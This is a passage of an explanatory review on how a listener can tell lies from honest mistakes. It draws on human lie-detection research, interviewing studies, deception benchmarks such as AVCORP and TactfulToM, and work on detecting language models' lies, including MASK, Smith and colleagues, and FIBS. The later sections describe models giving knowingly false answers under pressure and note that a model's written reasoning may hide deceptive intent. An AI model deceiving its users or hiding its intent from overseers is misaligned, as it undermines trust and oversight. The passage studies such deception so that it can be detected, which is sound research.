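If David tells every caller that Mark is out, his remark contains no information and the agent should stay at 90%. A naive agent drops to 32%, then to 2% if David repeats himself, because it treats the repetition as fresh evidence. Too much suspicion can be just as damaging. If David is honest and Mark has left, an agent that uses the last row becomes more confident that Mark is in after David says he is out.

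The naive model has two further weaknesses for an agent trying to distinguish lies from mistakes. It covers only what the speaker states, so the agent can't learn from a suspicious omission. It also uses a single number, ε, for every way a statement can be false. To separate lies from mistakes, the agent has to treat David's own belief as uncertain too. With that addition, its update becomes the odds calculation above once it is sure that Mark is in.

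Abdulhai and colleagues measured deception over a whole conversation by its effect on the listener's beliefs. Their measure, "belief misalignment", is how much further from the truth those beliefs are at the end than at the start, averaged over the speaker's utterances. A language model estimated the listener's beliefs. Twenty people rated 60 dialogues for deceptiveness, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment. Three measures that judged each utterance separately had correlations between 0.58 and 0.67 with the ratings.

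This supports the view that deception can build up over several utterances, but a hearer couldn't use the measure to catch a liar. Calculating it requires the true facts, which the hearer is trying to find out. It would also give the same score to a liar and to a sincere speaker who spread the same false beliefs. That matters less in their scenarios, where the speaker's instructions include the facts, so a seller who describes a small house as spacious, for example, already knows it is small.

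### When the right explanation is missing

An agent can correct a number such as ε as it learns more about David. It has a more serious problem if the true explanation isn't among those it is considering. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with a bargaining game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender received some money and offered a share of it to a receiver. If the receiver refused, neither got anything.

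The receiver assumed that the sender was one of three types. One made random offers, and the other two were self-interested. The self-interested types wanted to keep a certain amount and raised their offers after a refusal, so refusing was worthwhile only against them. The real sender was a fourth type, which could predict how the receiver would interpret its offers. It began with a fairly generous offer, which the self-interested types would almost never make, and then cut its offers sharply.

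The receiver concluded that the offers were random and didn't revise this for the rest of the game. Low offers didn't change this conclusion, because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one. The receiver saw every offer and applied the rules of probability correctly, but it could only divide its confidence among the three types of sender on its list. The sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected.

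Adding the fourth type to the list would help only until the agent met a more sophisticated sender. Alon and colleagues argue that an agent whose beliefs about others are nested to a fixed depth can't correctly model someone who reasons more deeply than it does. ViewGen sets no fixed depth, but it still has to stop nesting at some point, and a speaker who reasons one step further could exploit that.

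If the agent in the running example considered only lies and mistakes, it would be in the receiver's position. Their probabilities would always add up to 100%, so the agent would get an answer even if David was joking or talking about a different Mark.

Alon and colleagues propose that the victim compare the behaviour it expected with the behaviour it sees. A parasite that looks like an ant may get past a colony's guards, but the guards could still notice that it eats and does no work. The victim doesn't need to understand the deception. When the mismatch is large enough, it stops relying on its model of the other party and acts defensively, for example by refusing offers it would normally accept. In their simulations, this led to fairer outcomes and less exploitation.

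Such an alarm would give a dialogue agent reason to stop acting on David's word about Mark until it had checked with someone else, but it wouldn't show that David was lying. A colleague relying on a faulty staff rota might also say things the agent didn't expect, and Alon and colleagues warn that an oversensitive alarm could lead people to see deception where there is none.

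## How well do people and language models tell lies from mistakes?

Psychologists have measured how well people can tell whether a speaker is lying when, like the dialogue agent, they can't observe the speaker's beliefs. But the main experiments compare lies with truths and leave out honest mistakes. A mistaken speaker believes what he says, like someone telling the truth, but what he says is false, like most lies. The experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to how well people tell lies from mistakes if the judges went by how the speaker behaved, but a poor guide if they checked what he said against the facts.

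### Watching a stranger speak

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined 206 research reports in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 statements, each from a different speaker. A typical statement lasted 52 seconds, and in most experiments half of the statements were lies. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges had special training, used aids such as a polygraph, or already knew the speaker.

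On average, people judged correctly whether someone was lying 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, because they tended to believe what they heard. Results differed little between studies once Bond and DePaulo had allowed for chance variation. In studies where people recognised more of the lies, they usually also misjudged more of the truths, so they were apparently more suspicious but not much better at telling the two apart.

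Lies are probably much rarer in ordinary conversation than in these experiments. If 10 statements in 100 were lies, and people judged them as they did in the laboratory, they would call about 40 statements lies, but only about five of those would be lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) uses Bond and DePaulo's data to examine what the even split between lies and truths implies.

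The review included only studies that measured how accurately people told lies from truths, so its results don't directly show how well these judges would tell lies from mistakes. But if David is mistaken and sincerely thinks that Mark has gone home, he should look and sound much like someone telling the truth. People who watched him for a minute would then be about as bad at telling his mistake from a lie as the judges were at telling truths from lies. The judges were only about 1.2 times as likely to call a statement a lie when it was one as when it was true. In the earlier example, where there was an 18% chance that David was lying, a judge's verdict that he was lying would raise that chance to about 21%.

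People may do even worse with mistakes, because a mistaken speaker can seem confused. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which combined results from 153 samples of speakers and judges, reports that judging someone to be lying correlates strongly (0.59) with thinking they seem incompetent. If David hesitates because he isn't sure when Mark left, a listener could take his uncertainty for dishonesty. Bond and DePaulo also found that speakers look more deceptive when they have a special reason to want to be believed, which an honest speaker can have too.

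*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) reports that researchers agree nobody has demonstrated a simple verbal sign of deception that people can detect.

### Checking what the speaker says

Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, advises interviewers to ignore the speaker's manner. Some honest people, including some autistic people, come across as dishonest, and some liars are friendly, confident and full of detail. Levine recommends listening to what the person says and asking whether it makes sense given everything else the listener knows. An interviewer should investigate first, check whatever details they can, and revise the verdict as more information comes in. Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010) found that people detected deception more accurately when they could interpret a speaker's words in context.

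This advice helps a listener find false statements, but a false statement may still be a mistake. The dialogue agent has already found that David's remark conflicts with its knowledge. If it treated every such conflict as a lie, it would do well in an experiment that contained only lies and truths, but in ordinary conversation it would take every honest mistake for a lie.

Levine's idea of context includes more than the facts about Mark. It also includes the speaker's background and personal quirks, which can explain an error. Levine is dyslexic and sometimes transposes things, and a listener who didn't know this could misinterpret the result. He also has no visual memory, so he can't honestly describe something he saw in visual detail, and an investigator who expected such detail from a truthful witness would wrongly suspect him. The agent could use similar facts about David, for example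 that he often confuses Mark with another colleague who works on the same floor.

### Holding back the evidence

Unlike the judges in most of these experiments, a police interviewer can ask questions and often has evidence against the suspect. In *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, Hartwig (2005) reported four studies of whether this helps. The suspects were volunteers who either lied or told the truth.

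| Who judged | What happened in the interview | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 experienced police officers | They questioned a suspect in any way they liked | 56.7% |
| People watching an interview | The interviewer disclosed the evidence early | 42.9% |
| People watching an interview | The interviewer disclosed the evidence late | 61.7% |
| Police trainees | They had no training in using the evidence | 56.1% |
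| Police trainees | They had training in using the evidence strategically | 85.4% |

Being able to ask questions made little difference by itself. The experienced officers did no better when they questioned a suspect than when they watched a recording of a colleague doing so. Withholding the evidence until the suspect had given an account did help.

*Police officers' use of evidence to elicit admissions* explains why. A guilty suspect who doesn't know what the interviewer has found typically denies things the evidence shows, while an innocent one typically volunteers them. If the interviewer reveals the evidence at the start, the guilty suspect can invent a story that fits it. When Hartwig asked the suspects in the training study about their strategies, more of the guilty ones than the innocent ones said they had planned how to seem truthful, for instance by preparing an alibi. Innocent suspects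 said they had simply described what happened, apparently because they believed their innocence would show.

Later research supports the basic effect but is less clear about its size. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (Oleszkiewicz, 2021) updated an earlier review by Hartwig and colleagues and added studies in which the interviewer revealed the evidence gradually. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often than innocent ones, especially when the interviewer disclosed it late or gradually. However, Oleszkiewicz found signs that small studies had inflated some of the effects. The 85.4% comes from a single experiment with 82 trainees, so other interviewers may not reach it.

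Hartwig's definition of deception excludes a witness who gives false testimony because of a faulty memory. But the interviewing technique relies on contradictions between the statement and the evidence, and such a witness would contradict the evidence too. Suppose the agent keeps quiet about hearing Mark and asks David when Mark left. David will make up a time if he is lying, or give the time he believes if he is mistaken, and either answer will conflict with what the agent knows.

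The technique might work better if the agent held back evidence about what David knows. Suppose it has learned that David and Mark spoke at half past two, and it asks David when he last saw Mark. If David thinks that Mark went home soon afterwards, he has no reason to hide the conversation. If he is lying, he may say that he hasn't seen Mark since the morning. That would also be false, but harder to explain as a mistake, because people usually remember whom they spoke to half an hour ago. Hartwig did not test this extension, and a careful liar could defeat it by admitting to the conversation and saying that Mark left right afterwards.

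### Honest mistakes in a game of hidden enemies

*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of dialogues labelled for both lies and honest mistakes. It contains 5,000 utterances from 250 simulated games of Avalon, in which players with secret roles try to work out who is on their side. In this simplified version, three of the five players are Good and two are Evil. The Evil players know everyone's role, while each Good player knows only their own. In every round a small team goes on a quest, and any Evil member can secretly make it fail. The players then discuss what happened. One of the Good players, the Investigator, speaks last and tries to identify the Evil players.

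Language models wrote the dialogue. Each of the other four players received a tactic from a list of 37, and a model then wrote a remark to fit it. Of the 5,000 utterances, 4,000 have such a label. The other 1,000 are the Investigator's, and each comes with a written chain of reasoning. These are some of the labels for saying something false:

| Label | What the speaker does | Who may use it | Utterances |
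|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Says something false in good faith | Good players | 16 |
| Sincere false belief | Expresses a lasting false belief | Good players | 27 |
| Rationalized error | Defends a factual mistake with bad reasoning | Either side | 22 |
| Strategic fabrication | Invents plausible details to deceive | Evil players | 19 |
| Hard lying | Says the opposite of what they know to be true | Evil players | 22 |
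| Bold falsehoods | Lies so brazenly that listeners may not question it | Evil players | 18 |

The first two labels cover only 43 of the 4,000 labelled remarks, or about 1%, while the most common label, for sharing evidence, covers 701.

The Investigator's reasoning resembles the nested beliefs that Lee and Wilks's hearer needs. For each player, the Investigator explains their behaviour once assuming they are Good and once assuming they are Evil, then gives a level of suspicion and estimates what the player believes. For strong suspects, the Investigator also infers what they want it to believe. In one game, a two-player quest fails and one of the two deflects the blame. The Investigator strongly suspects this player and infers that they expect the ambiguity to delay an accusation.

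Saad and colleagues used the collection to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to play the Investigator, then tested it on 25 games held out of the training. The best version named exactly the right two players in 18 of them. Of four frontier models tested on the same games, Claude Opus 5.5 also got 18, while the other three got between 12 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and 16 (GPT-5.6 Sol). Without the training, Qwen3-8B got 6 or 12, depending on how the researchers worded the task. Picking two of the four suspects at random would get about four games right on average.

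The detector did less well on games between people. In 20 such games, every trained version identified Evil players round by round better than the untrained model did. But the version that had done best on the simulated games ended up naming exactly the right pair in only 7 of the 20. The untrained model did so in 4 with the same type of prompt and in 8 with a different one. A model trained on dialogue written by other models may learn patterns that human liars don't share. The human games also had six players and extra roles.

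None of these results shows whether the detector can tell a lie from a mistake. Some versions learned to predict the tactic behind each remark, so Saad and colleagues could have compared the predictions for honest mistakes and hard lies, but they report only how well the detectors found the Evil players.

Finding a hidden opponent in this game is a different task, because a player's role determines most of what the dialogue agent has to infer in David's case. Once the Investigator knows that a player is Evil, it can treat that player's false accusations as lies, because the Evil players know who is Evil. A Good player's false accusations are mistakes, because Good players have no reason to lie. David has no such role, and he can be mistaken on Monday and lie on Tuesday, so catching Tuesday's lie doesn't show whether he was also lying on Monday.

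The Investigator can also succeed without judging any particular statement, by using the fact that there are exactly two Evil players and the record of who was on each failed quest. Many of the Evil players' remarks are literally true, since their tactics include stressing minor facts and presenting accurate information misleadingly. A detector could identify an Evil player and still be wrong about which of that player's remarks were lies.

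However, the quest results alone pointed to a single pair in only 12 of the 250 games, whereas the Investigator's written reasoning named the right pair in 233. The model that wrote the reasoning didn't know the players' roles. A second model chose between two versions of it and knew the roles when it had to break a tie, which could have made the reasoning look better than it was. This probably made little difference, because two people who didn't know the roles nearly always chose the same version. The dialogue evidently contains useful information about who is deceptive, but the results don't show whether it can be used to tell individual lies from mistakes.

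### White lies

In other tests, the language model reads a conversation as an outsider and answers questions about it. In *TactfulToM*, Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on white lies, which people tell to protect someone's feelings or keep the peace. The benchmark has about 6,700 questions on 100 conversations, each built around a truth, a lie and the real reason for the lie. For example, to turn down an invitation politely, someone says they already have a reservation that evening.

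The liar and any accomplice know the whole story, an observer knows only the truth, and the target hears only the lie. The researchers created these differences by having characters leave the conversation for a while so that the others could talk without them. A model that reads the whole conversation has to track what each character has heard separately from what it has read.

The questions cover several steps that a hearer would need to take:

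- **What each person believes.** This includes what one character thinks another believes.
- **Whether the statement is true.** The model must recognise that the liar said something false.
- **Why the speaker said it.** The model must identify the kind motive, not just the falsehood.
- **Who could tell or detect the lie.** The model must work out which characters have the necessary information.

Some conversations state a truth that directly contradicts the lie, for example that the speaker has no reservation. Others include only a vaguer truth, such as that the speaker hasn't decided what to do that evening. The hardest ones give the real reason but never state the truth, so the model has to infer that the statement is a lie.

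All nine models did substantially worse than people. GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models did best. Asking a model to reason step by step didn't consistently help, and some models designed for reasoning did worse than ordinary ones from the same company. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models could track who believed what but often failed to use this to interpret the lie. In the running example, a model might correctly identify that David thinks Mark is in but not why he said otherwise.

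The mistaken beliefs in these conversations belong to the people who hear the lies. The target who accepts the story about the reservation is sincerely wrong, while the person who told it is lying, and a model has to represent both. It doesn't have to decide whether a speaker is lying or mistaken, because the speakers in question always know they are lying. One of the five types of white lie covers up the liar's own mistake, such as breaking something, but the liar knows about that mistake and so doesn't hold a mistaken belief about it.

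The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are better at some kinds of reasoning about other minds. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play games against computer opponents of varying sophistication. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit each opponent, and did better than the human players. In a second game, where an employee decides whether to work and an employer decides whether to check, GPT-5 did about as well as people.

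These results don't show that GPT-5 would understand white lies, since nobody lies in either game. A better score also doesn't always come from a better understanding of the opponent. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff in the second game rose from 14.2 to 22.4 when it was told to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own, even though its predictions were less accurate than coin flips.

### When the speaker is a language model

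Like David, a language model can make a statement that may be a lie or a mistake. Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can ask a model the same question twice, giving it a reason to mislead only once, and it won't remember the first conversation during the second.

MASK, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues published in 2025, makes this kind of comparison between a model's answer under pressure and a belief established separately, for example by asking the question neutrally or by including the relevant fact in the model's instructions. If the model gives a false answer P under pressure but answers not(P) when it has no reason to mislead, the comparison indicates a lie. If it answers P both times, it is mistaken. A neutral answer of not(P) supplies bel(Speaker, not(P)), which Lee and Wilks's hearer needs in order to recognise a lie but usually doesn't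 have.

However, the comparison works only if the model believes the same thing on both occasions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this assumption can fail, and that an apparent lie may have other explanations.

One is role-play. In an example taken from MASK, the model's instructions cast it as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. Only the agent knows about a recent security incident, and the President asks if everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, which MASK would count as dishonest. But the answer also described the agent snapping to attention and keeping his face calm, as if the model were writing a story. The model may not have been trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor who speaks a false line on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience.

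Smith and colleagues tested how realistic such scenarios seem by asking several Google models whether they would expect to see instructions like these in real use. The larger and newer models generally judged most of the MASK instructions much less plausible than instructions from real applications. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it was an AI safety researcher or an engineer. These answers aren't conclusive, because the questions may have led the model to assess how artificial the scenarios were, which it may not have done while playing the secret agent.

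Another explanation is that the instructions changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. Gemini then said it was Qwen, which it doesn't say without those instructions, so comparing the two answers would indicate a lie. But it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim without strong evidence against it or prompts designed to break its instructions. It dropped the claim more easily when the researchers told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. With the MASK scenarios, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, in which case it was mistaken and not lying.

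The second explanation is the more serious problem for telling lies from mistakes. If a model is playing a part, it may not be deceiving anyone, but it still knows that its words are false, so the comparison correctly rules out a mistake. If the instructions have changed the model's belief, however, the comparison mislabels a sincere error as a lie. ViewGen's hearer can also mistake a sincere error for a lie when its information about David is out of date.

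Smith and colleagues point out that a model that is keeping up a lie may also lie if researchers ask what it believes while it is still under pressure. The researchers then have to infer its belief from its answers in other situations, so they face the original problem again.

A false answer can also be deliberate without being an attempt to deceive. In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to make a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Comparing the wrong answer with the model's usual one would suggest a lie, but a model that wanted to mislead the user would be unlikely to say that its answer was deliberately wrong.

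The answer may also be a habit. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, habit is the better explanation. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. David might likewise tell every caller that Mark is out without thinking about whether it is true.

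Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers evidence they can't get from a person. Smith and colleagues accept that when a model writes that it intends to deceive the user, its answer can usually be clearly labelled as deception. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so a model that states no such intention may still be deceiving the user.

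### Three grounds for saying that a model believes something

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these difficulties by setting aside intent. They look only for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes but believes to be false. A deliberately wrong answer therefore counts even if the model isn't trying to fool anyone, but a misleading statement that the model believes to be true doesn't. A true statement also counts if the model believes it is false, like the "erroneous lie" in Sartre's story.

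They still have to establish what the model believes, and accept any one of three grounds. In the table, the model has said P, and the last column gives a comparable reason to think David believes not(P).

| Ground | Why the model counts as believing not(P) | Comparable evidence about David |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the context | The text before its answer clearly shows not(P), for example in the output of a tool it has used | He has just opened a message from Mark saying "I'm at my desk" |
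| Neutral elicitation | It would very probably say not(P) if the researchers removed the pressure to say P and changed as little else as possible | He tells a friend that Mark is in when he has nothing to gain |
| Training | It could not have done well on its training material without learning not(P) | His job is to keep the register of who is in the building |

The first ground is practical because anyone who reads the conversation can see the evidence, so researchers can label a statement without testing the model that made it. But a speaker can have evidence without taking it in. If a model overlooks one line in a long document and then contradicts it, it has made a mistake, yet on this ground it would count as knowing better. David could likewise have opened Mark's message without reading it. Such an oversight is less likely the more prominent the evidence is and the more recently the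 speaker saw it.

The second ground uses the same kind of comparison as MASK, with stricter conditions. The researchers must expect the pressure to push the model towards P because of its training, and the neutral version must not introduce a different incentive. These conditions make it more likely that the pressure caused the change in the answer. They don't show whether the pressure changed only what the model said or also what it believed, so Smith and colleagues' example of Gemini and Qwen is still a problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their approach avoids many, but not all, of the problems Smith and colleagues raised.

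The third ground works best for well-known facts, which almost any capable model will have learned. It also applies to models that researchers have trained to hold a particular belief. It is weaker for facts that can change after training. A model may have learned who runs a company and then read in a user's message that someone else has taken over. If it repeats the user's claim, it may sincerely have updated its belief.

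A dialogue agent could use the first and third grounds with a human speaker such as David if it knew what he had read or what his job required. The second is much harder to apply to a person. Someone who suspects a language model of lying can ask it the same question in a new conversation, without the pressure. If the agent rings David again, he will remember his first answer, and if he was lying he has a reason to repeat it.
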